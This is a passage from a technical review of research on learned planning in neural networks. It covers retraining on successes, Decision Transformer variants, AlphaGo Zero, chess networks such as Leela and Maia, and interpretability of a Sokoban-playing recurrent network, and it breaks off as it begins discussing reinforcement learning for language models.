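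Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own successes. Suppose the model, conditioned on winning, plays many games, and a new model is trained on the ones it wins. One-third of the games start with a diamond, and the model wins all of them. The other two-thirds start with a heart, and it wins half of those. The winning games are therefore split evenly between the two first cards. Douglas and colleagues give only the first value in the table, 1/3, but repeating this calculation gives the rest.

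| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each round doubles the odds of a diamond, since a first diamond now wins twice as often as a first heart.

To state the general result, let $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ be the policy obtained by conditioning $\pi$ on success:

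$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a\mid s)=p_\pi(a\mid s,\,R=1)$$

Starting from a policy $\pi_0$, each round of retraining produces $\pi_k=\mathcal{G}(\pi_{k-1})$. Douglas and colleagues prove that the policies converge to some optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)=0$$

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a fixed starting state. The reward is either 0 or 1, and its probability depends only on the final state and action. The first policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The theorem also assumes that each round of conditioning is exact, as if the model predicted perfectly from unlimited games.

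The proof works backward from the last decision. There, each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and rescales the results to add up to 1, so that

$$\pi_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,p(R=1\mid s,a)^k$$

Actions with a lower chance of success gradually disappear. Once the last decision is close to optimal, the success rate after each second-to-last action reflects a good final choice, so the same argument applies to the second-to-last decision.

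Retraining can also overcome luck. In the example where success was equally likely to come from the 99 percent action and the 1 percent action, one round of retraining raises the probability of the good action from one-half to 99 percent. But this depends on the assumption about rewards. If one action always gives a reward of 0.99 and the other occasionally gives 1, a model asked for exactly 1 and retrained on the runs that earned it will keep choosing the worse action. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for a broader family of methods, the results of repeated retraining change continuously around deterministic environments, so a sufficiently small amount of randomness does little harm.

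Judging the first card by good later play removes the incoherence. The model's own games are one source of that information, but the theorem does not show that the model has to act. The random players' games already include some with three diamonds, and dynamic programming on those recordings would find that a first diamond can lead to a certain win. Retraining does not require the network to plan either, since it can learn to start with a diamond as a habit.

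### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on victory and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the resulting games, and repeated the process once. To measure incoherence, they used the divergence between the model's moves with and without the request to win, based on the definition

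$$\kappa(\pi)=\sum_{s}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)$$

A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the figures are averages over four repetitions.

| Model conditioned on victory | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
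| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after fine-tuning, even when it moved second, although it had moved first in every fine-tuning game. Incoherence fell after the first round and then rose. In games where the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it began.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. Even in the three-cards game, the first card's contribution to $\kappa$ rises from 0.057 to 0.059 after the first conditioning, before it starts to fall. But the experiment only weakly supports the claim that reduced incoherence explains the better play, because it included no comparison with a model fine-tuned on another player's games. The improvement may have come simply from training on more games with good moves.

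### Letting the model act during training

Retraining closes the loop because the model's actions produce its later training data, but the training itself is still prediction. The Online Decision Transformer, a 2022 extension of the Decision Transformer, works similarly. The model first learns from recordings and then acts with a high target return. If it aims for 100 and earns 40, the method relabels the run as an example of how to earn 40 and trains on it by ordinary prediction. The recordings gradually reflect more of the model's own play, which should reduce incoherence.

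Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, relay an objection from Yan and others. This training teaches the model how its action should change when the target return changes, but to improve, the model needs to know how the return would change if it took a different action. A run labeled with a return of 40 doesn't directly show whether a different action would have earned 60.

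Luo and Zhu replace prediction with reinforcement learning. In their main method, GRPO-DT, the simulator returns to the same state several times, and the model continues from it each time. Training then raises the probability of continuations that earned more than the group's average. Luo and Zhu had to stop relabeling returns because their method compares an action's probability under the new and old policies. If the model chose an action with a target return of 100, calculating its old probability with a target of 40 makes the comparison meaningless.

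The table gives average scores. ODT+TD3, an earlier method by Yan and others, keeps the prediction loss of the Online Decision Transformer and adds a small amount of reinforcement learning.

| Initial recordings | No online training | Online Decision Transformer | ODT+TD3 | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random actions | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 106.7 |
| Walking robots, medium skill | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 129.6 |
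| Robot hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 109.2 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

All three online methods let the model act, yet their results differ, which suggests that how training scores the actions matters more here than where the inputs come from. GRPO-DT interacted with the environment several times to tens of times as much as the other two, which may explain part of its lead. The Online Decision Transformer and ODT+TD3 are easier to compare because both reuse stored experience heavily, although ODT+TD3 also uses reinforcement learning in its initial training. When the recordings came from random actions, adding reinforcement learning raised the average from 20.1 to 82.3.

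The repairs therefore differ in whether the model acts during training and in what its training rewards.

| Repair | Does the model act during training? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | No | Predicting recorded actions, given a group's average return |
| Highest recorded return from each state | No | Predicting recorded actions, given their return |
| Retraining on successful games | Yes | Predicting the model's own successful actions |
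| Online Decision Transformer | Yes | Predicting the model's own actions, given the return they earned |
| ODT+TD3 | Yes | Mostly prediction, with some weight on estimated reward |
| GRPO-DT | Yes | Actions that earn more than the alternatives |

Luo and Zhu measured only scores and did not examine the networks' activations. A walking robot can earn a high score with well-timed reflexes, so these gains are evidence of better control but don't show whether the networks learned to plan.

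## Predicting moves and learning by self-play

Planning is easier to look for in chess and Go than in robot control, because a researcher can work out the best line of play and check whether a network represents it. Some networks that play these games learn to predict human moves, and some learn to predict a search program's evaluations. Others learn by self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues define in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as an agent playing against copies or past versions of itself.

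### The better predictor and the better player

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared self-play with imitation of people. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and used no human games. The program's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ that estimates who will win.

A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves through a tree of possible continuations. At every position $s$ in the tree, it takes the move $a$ that maximizes

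$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has found after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves the network favors and shifts toward those with higher average values. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 rounds, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

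Training then fits the network to the search. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, the loss for one position is

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the search's probability. In the first 30 moves of a game, $\pi_a$ is simply the share of rounds that went to that move. If the network gave a move 10 percent but the search tried it in 1,200 of 1,600 rounds, training raises the network's probability toward 75 percent. The improved network then guides the search in later games. The second term of the loss is ordinary prediction, with the search's preferences in place of a recorded move.

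For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on recorded human games, setting $\pi_a$ to 1 for the move the person played. The table shows how well the networks predicted moves and winners in professional games. The error in predicting winners is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting winners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
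| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted moves better than the self-play network but was worse at predicting winners. The self-play network was also far more useful for playing. When each network guided a search, the self-play player beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting training.

In chess, too, a stronger player is not necessarily a better predictor of human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating band. The best network predicted just over 52 percent of moves, while no version of two much stronger engines got above 46 percent. Adding tree search to Maia made its predictions worse. This would make sense if a better plan helps prediction only when the person would have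 followed it.

The Go result is weaker evidence about planning inside networks. Both players relied on a hand-written search, so the match showed which network guided a search better. Without search, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the complete program. (A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) Still, the network alone came close to the 3,144 rating of an earlier AlphaGo that used search and had beaten the European champion, so it had evidently learned much of what a search could find.

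### Compressing a search into one forward pass

Training a network to reproduce the results of a search compresses the search into one forward pass, a single run through the network from input to output. The search can examine positions one after another for as long as time allows, but the network has a fixed number of layers. With about 30 legal moves per chess position, there are about 27,000 sequences of three moves and 24 million sequences of five, counting each player's turn as one move. No network of ordinary size could work through them all. The network might learn features that usually accompany the search's results, such as a knight attacking the king and queen at once, or it might look ahead along a few promising lines.

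An idealized calculation shows how repeated compression can put a deep search into a network. Let $V_0$ be −1 if the player to move is checkmated and 0 for every other position. A search looks one move ahead, a new network learns the results exactly, and the next search uses that network:

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\left[-V_{k-1}(s_a)\right]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign switches to the opponent's point of view. The rules fix the value of finished games. $V_1$ is 1 wherever the player can give checkmate immediately, and $V_3$ is 1 wherever the player can force checkmate by their second turn. Each search in this process looks at most one move ahead. The network that computes $V_3$ might not look ahead at all if it can recognize these positions from their features.

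Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, attempted the compression in one round, without self-play by the learner. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish ran for 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

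Transformers with up to 270 million parameters then learned to predict which of 128 bands each estimate fell into. To choose a move, software runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value. Because the software only compares immediate moves, any look-ahead beyond them has to happen inside the network.

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between these transformers and several engines, including AlphaZero, the chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, a later engine of the same kind. Some of the engines played with their search switched off.

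| Player | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position values only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
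| Leela, 400 rounds of search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast online games against people, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in the puzzles had appeared in training, so memorization cannot explain the results. The transformer was still rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Increasing the transformer's size from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take better designs or training methods rather than more scale. The transformer also receives only the current position as input, so it needs a workaround to avoid accidental draws by repetition.

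A large enough collection of learned patterns might produce the same ratings as an internal search, so the next step is to examine the activations.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the Leela network with its external search removed. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can study what it computes about a particular square.

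They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version of Leela did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has to choose the first of these moves, and if it looks ahead to the third, information about h4 should affect its choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on one square at a time. They took the patched activations from a board with a small change, such as a missing piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move, reduced the log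 odds by only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. In the example, it would move information from the activations for h4 to those for g6. Blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

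Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from reading the destination square when the third move was a rook move, and did the same for knights and bishops. This should hide what the piece would do after arriving. This intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A simple probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random parameters.

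The network thus represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one, which is planning. The evidence comes from hard puzzles that Leela solved. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also covered only the best line of play, so they don't show whether Leela compared it with another.

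### From one line to several

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Replacing activations at the fifth move's destination square affected the network's choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy but did better than a probe on a random network. The head in layer 12 also appeared to carry information from later moves back to the first.

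How well this worked depended on which squares the moves shared. The effect was strong when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weak when the player next recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The pattern was similar early and late in the line. This is some evidence for a reusable procedure, although one that works only for certain kinds of position. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

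Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela chose about equally often. Disturbing the activations at the destination of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to begin the other line. So the later part of each line seems to affect whether Leela starts it, and the network processes both lines in the same forward pass.

This result requires less interaction between the lines than it may seem to. The network gives every move a score, and the final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If A and B have equal scores and are the only serious candidates, lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability from 50 to 73 percent, even if nothing in the network compares them. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 handled the two lines independently when both had the pattern it responds to. Leela can fairly be described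 as able to evaluate two lines in parallel and choose between them at the output. This is a limited form of learned search, well short of the external search, which uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine next.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same Leela network sometimes worked out lines and rejected them, as a search would, even though they were correct. They applied the network's final move-selection step to the activations of earlier layers to see what it would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favored the winning move but the full network chose another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

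The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles. Activations at the destination of the third move still had an unusually large influence on the first move, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the last layers toward safe play in general.

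They tested this by changing the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore solutions the network had found and then rejected. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network would do better on them even without recovering a rejected line. In ordinary games, the last layers raise the network's rating from 1670 at layer 13 to 2268 at the output.

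In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the forgotten move than after the move it chose. A good search would reject a line only if an alternative led to a better position, so the network rejected these lines for some other reason. One part of the network worked out the line, but another part outweighed it with a rule that is usually sound. A network can therefore learn to look ahead without the result determining its move.

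### Where the loop is

According to an appendix by Jenner and colleagues, the Leela network they studied learned by supervised prediction of an earlier model's search results, not by playing. Its training was therefore open-loop, although the process that produced the data was closed-loop. This complicates crediting the network's look-ahead to self-play.

Jenner and colleagues note that the objective is similar to AlphaZero's, in which the network also learns to match a search. Suppose someone saved every batch of AlphaGo Zero's training data and fed the batches, in order, to a second network with the same starting parameters. The second network would end up identical to the first, although none of its outputs had influenced anything. In this kind of training, the loop can affect the network only through the data, by determining which positions are added and how good the targets are.

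| Network | Who produced the positions | What the network learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained Go network, Maia | People | Human moves |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformers | People | Stockfish's evaluations |
| Leela, as Jenner and colleagues studied it | An earlier Leela model with search | The results of that search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own recent versions with search | The results of that search |

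The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and the human-trained Go network changes both the training targets and the positions. To isolate the effect of the targets, a researcher could train two networks of the same design on the same human positions, one to predict the human moves and the other to predict the results of a search. To isolate the effect of the positions, one could keep Stockfish's evaluations as targets but take the positions from the learner's own games, much as DAgger would. To test the whole loop, one could train one network by self-play and another, with different starting parameters, on the saved games. Each comparison would need the look-ahead tests as well as ratings.

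Silver and colleagues carried out part of the last experiment, but their purpose was to compare network designs. They trained four networks on a fixed set of 2 million games that AlphaGo Zero had played, and these networks could also guide a search. Two design changes each improved play by around 600 points, so anyone who compares different networks and attributes every difference to the training data could be badly misled.

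Ruoss and colleagues' tournament offers a rough comparison. Their largest transformer, trained on human positions, scored 2299, almost the same as Leela's move probabilities at 2292. Good training targets can therefore take a network to about the same strength without self-play by the learner. Leela's position values are a closer match to the transformer, because they also require evaluating each move separately, and they scored 2418 with a smaller network. Unlike the transformer, the engines also receive the history of the game. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from comparisons between engine families.

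Leela's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles could come from bad training targets or from positions missing from its training data. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates this data on the puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the winning move. The targets would therefore have been right if the positions had occurred in training. They think most of the positions never did. If so, self-play lacked the variety of positions needed to correct the mistakes.

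These results come from networks that could imitate a search in their training data, so they don't settle whether a network can learn to plan from reward alone. Testing that requires experiments with no search in the training data.

### Networks that learned from human games

A network trained only to predict human moves might also learn to look ahead, since predicting a strong player's move may require it. If so, look-ahead would require neither self-play nor search results. There is some evidence that human game records can teach tactics. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older language model, solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero did using its move probabilities without search. But the result does not show how the language model found the moves.

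Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked inside Maia-3, a network built to imitate people. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can ask for the move of a beginner or an expert without changing any parameters. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

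$$\frac{\sum_{l}l\,m_l}{\sum_{l}m_l}$$

where $m_l$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $l$. For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, this average rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings, in a network with only eight layers. For similar attacks by other pieces it rose by a little over half a layer.

Litman notes a resemblance to human players, who plan more deeply as they gain expertise. However, a shift to deeper layers doesn't necessarily mean that the network looks further ahead. If it did, the shift would probably be larger for longer calculations. In puzzles, Litman compared the shift for the solution with the shift for the network's best other move. The solution shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for checkmate in one turn, 0.10 for two turns and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. Even blunders moved to deeper layers as the rating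 increased.

Litman did not test whether Maia-3 represents future moves. Jenner and colleagues' method should be fairly easy to adapt, since Maia-3 also uses one token for each square. The most informative test would be to set the rating high, choose puzzles the network solves, and replace the activations at the destination square of the third move. Repeating the test at a low rating would show whether any look-ahead depends on the player the network imitates.

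## Planning learned from reward alone in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a network has learned to plan without any search or expert moves in its training data. The player walks around a walled grid, usually eight squares by eight, and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the player can no longer win.

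Other mistakes look like progress. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor, so the player must move it out of the way and come back to it later. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on such puzzles with a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing it off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. They discounted later rewards by 3 percent per step, so a finishing bonus 30 steps away counts as

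$$10\times0.97^{30}\approx4.0$$

This is still four times the reward for the hasty push, so training favors a network that leaves the target empty for now.

### A recurrent network with several updates per move

Guez and colleagues' main network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, so it carries activations from one move to the next. The activations form a grid that matches the board, and each update combines a square's activations mainly with those of its neighbors. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

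The training was model-free: the researchers gave the network no model of what each move would do and no search program. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of future reward. After a move $a_t$, a version of the policy gradient adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\big(g_t-v_\theta(h_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the network has observed so far and $g_t$ is, roughly, the discounted reward from that step onward. A move becomes more likely if it earned more than the network expected.

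After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 percent of new levels. Guez and colleagues then blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of each level while it continued to update its activations. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, as one would expect if the network was using the time to plan. A simpler recurrent network without the grid did not improve. But this evidence is only behavioral, and a network that had learned rules of thumb might also need several updates to choose a move.

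Training on reward apparently also taught the DRC to take extra steps, despite the penalty for each, so that it could compute more before making a push it could not undo. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a version that could not stand still and lost 0.1 points per step. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. Versions that lost fewer points for waiting than for moving replaced many of their circling steps with waiting.

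### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. They expected it to store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The answers depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching it play the rest of the level.

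A linear probe that read only the 32 activations at one square in one layer predicted both answers far better than a probe that read the board itself. Probes that predicted the network's move a given number of steps later did only a little better than ones that read the board. The network therefore seems to represent its plan more as directions tied to squares than as a sequence of moves.

Bush and colleagues displayed these arrows after each update to watch plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the network first marked a short route through a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one because the player could not get behind the box to push it along the short route. In another, it first planned routes for two boxes to the same target, then rerouted the one that could go elsewhere. When the researchers added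 a wall across a planned route during play, the network found a way around, but it sometimes kept its old plan when they removed a wall to open a shorter route.

These levels were designed to make planning easy to see, so they don't show how often it happens. A test on 1,000 episodes provides broader evidence. While the network waited for five steps, its plan became a better prediction of what it would later do.

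In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They did best on findings about what the activations represent and did not discover that the network plans in both directions. The study is limited as a replication because Chung worked on both studies and the AI models' training data may have included the original paper.

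### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its activations $g$ at chosen squares by adding the direction $w_k$ that a probe had learned for answer $k$:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers marked the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route. For comparison, they also added random directions of similar size.

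| Layer changed | Player's route, learned direction | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, learned direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions gave widely varying results, but the learned directions did much better on average at every layer. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route. The arrows therefore help determine the network's moves, so it is planning.

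They also built 200 levels like the corridor puzzle described above. The network solved none when it had to move immediately, but the vast majority after enough waiting. Adding an arrow that showed the player entering the corridor, or the first box moving aside, let the network solve some of these levels without waiting. Its failures therefore seem to come from acting before the plan is complete.

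Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once a probe could decode its plans well. Both improve with training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence that one depends on the other, but the interventions make this dependence more plausible.

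### How the network extends and abandons routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning algorithm from the network's parameters in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026). The DRC's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of them carry parts of the plan. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will move right.

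Erasing the state these 59 path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by only 10.5 percent. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

A plan starts with a few active squares next to each box and target, and connections between neighboring squares extend it. If a box is going to move right, these connections activate the "right" channel at the next square along. Mirror-image connections extend routes backward from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. These connections encode where a push will leave a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the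 game.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. When a route runs into a wall, the connections that extended the route carry the negative values back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another branch grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in channels that store distant moves. The figure was 48.9 percent in channels for near-future moves, where negative values also have other uses.

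When several directions compete at one square, the channels for near moves suppress one another until only the strongest remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then one became inactive. When the researchers removed the connections that caused the suppression, both routes stayed active.

This pattern of suppression emerged after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training. The same main structures appeared in four other DRC networks with different starting parameters. Strengthening the connections that update and maintain the plan let the original network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). The account does not yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent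 reason.

### Whether the network compares routes by value

In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not do this, partly because they could not find a representation of each plan's value.

The later study found something closer to a value, a strength for each route that targets increase and obstacles reduce. The network chooses the strongest route. But the strength does not account for the route's length, even though every extra step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is complete sooner. If routes grew by one square per update from each end, a 7-square route would be complete after four updates and a 13-square route after seven.

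Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by partly filling in both routes for the network. It chose the long, 13-square route when each route had two squares left to fill in, but chose the short route when the long one had three squares left and the short one had two. They tested this on only one level, but the result is hard to explain if the network was comparing the routes' total lengths.

The DRC can therefore represent competing routes, abandon those that fail and choose one of the rest. This is learned search in the sense of comparing courses of action, and it goes further than the parallel lines of play found in the chess network Leela. But the comparison is crude, because it depends on which route connects first and most strongly, not on how much reward each would earn.

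Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the network is proof that mesa-optimizers can act in an environment. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimizer must represent an objective internally. The claim is reasonable if a tendency to strengthen routes that join boxes to targets counts as such an objective. It is weaker if the network must represent a separate score for each plan, since its preference for short routes comes only from the timing of the planning process.

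### What the result isolates, and what it leaves open

Unlike Leela, the DRC had no search results or demonstrations to copy. It learned to plan from reward and the consequences of its own moves. This shows that closed-loop training can produce planning by itself, at least in one setting, but it does not show that such training is necessary.

The DRC's grid and repeated updates are well suited to drawing routes on a board. *Thinker* (2023), a paper on a different planning system, suggests this is why the DRC does so well at Sokoban. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network without the grid solved only 74 percent of new levels. This design may not be essential for planning, though, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, an image-processing network with no memory between moves.

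Evidence from other environments is limited. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used probes to decode position over time from recurrent networks that had learned to forage in a simulated world. It interprets this as a sign that the networks can plan, but decoding alone is weak evidence of planning.

The training set also contained 900,000 generated levels, and according to the diversity argument, this much variety should favor search over memorized responses. When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on 10,000 levels instead, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. With 1,000, it did worse even on the levels it trained on, perhaps because a larger set contains more easy levels to start learning from. Guez and colleagues did not examine the activations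 of the networks trained on smaller sets, so it is unclear whether less variety also led to less planning.

The most direct way to isolate the effect of acting would be to train a second DRC to imitate the first one's recorded moves, then repeat the probes and interventions. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is a brief experiment by Guez and colleagues, who trained the same designs to imitate an expert policy. They report that the larger network predicted the expert's moves better on new levels, but they do not report whether either network planned.

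Such an imitator might well learn to plan. The recordings would include many positions only a few pushes from the end, which could prepare it for longer plans, much as training on varied goals did in Frydenlund's work on the path-star task. Learning when to wait would be harder, because although the imitator could copy the first network's circling, its training would not reward it for circling when its own plan was unfinished.

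## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

The DRC began its training on Sokoban with random parameters, so its planning came from reward. A language model has already learned a great deal from text when reinforcement learning begins. If its scores then rise, this may be because it writes out more of its reasoning before it answers, because it makes fewer mistakes in its own text or recovers from them better, or because it has learned to plan in a way it could not before. Only the last of these would show that acting creates planning, and most experiments don't measure it.

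### Training a model on its own attempts

The usual method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. The model writes a response, and the program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it.

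In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem. Each response $i$ gets an advantage

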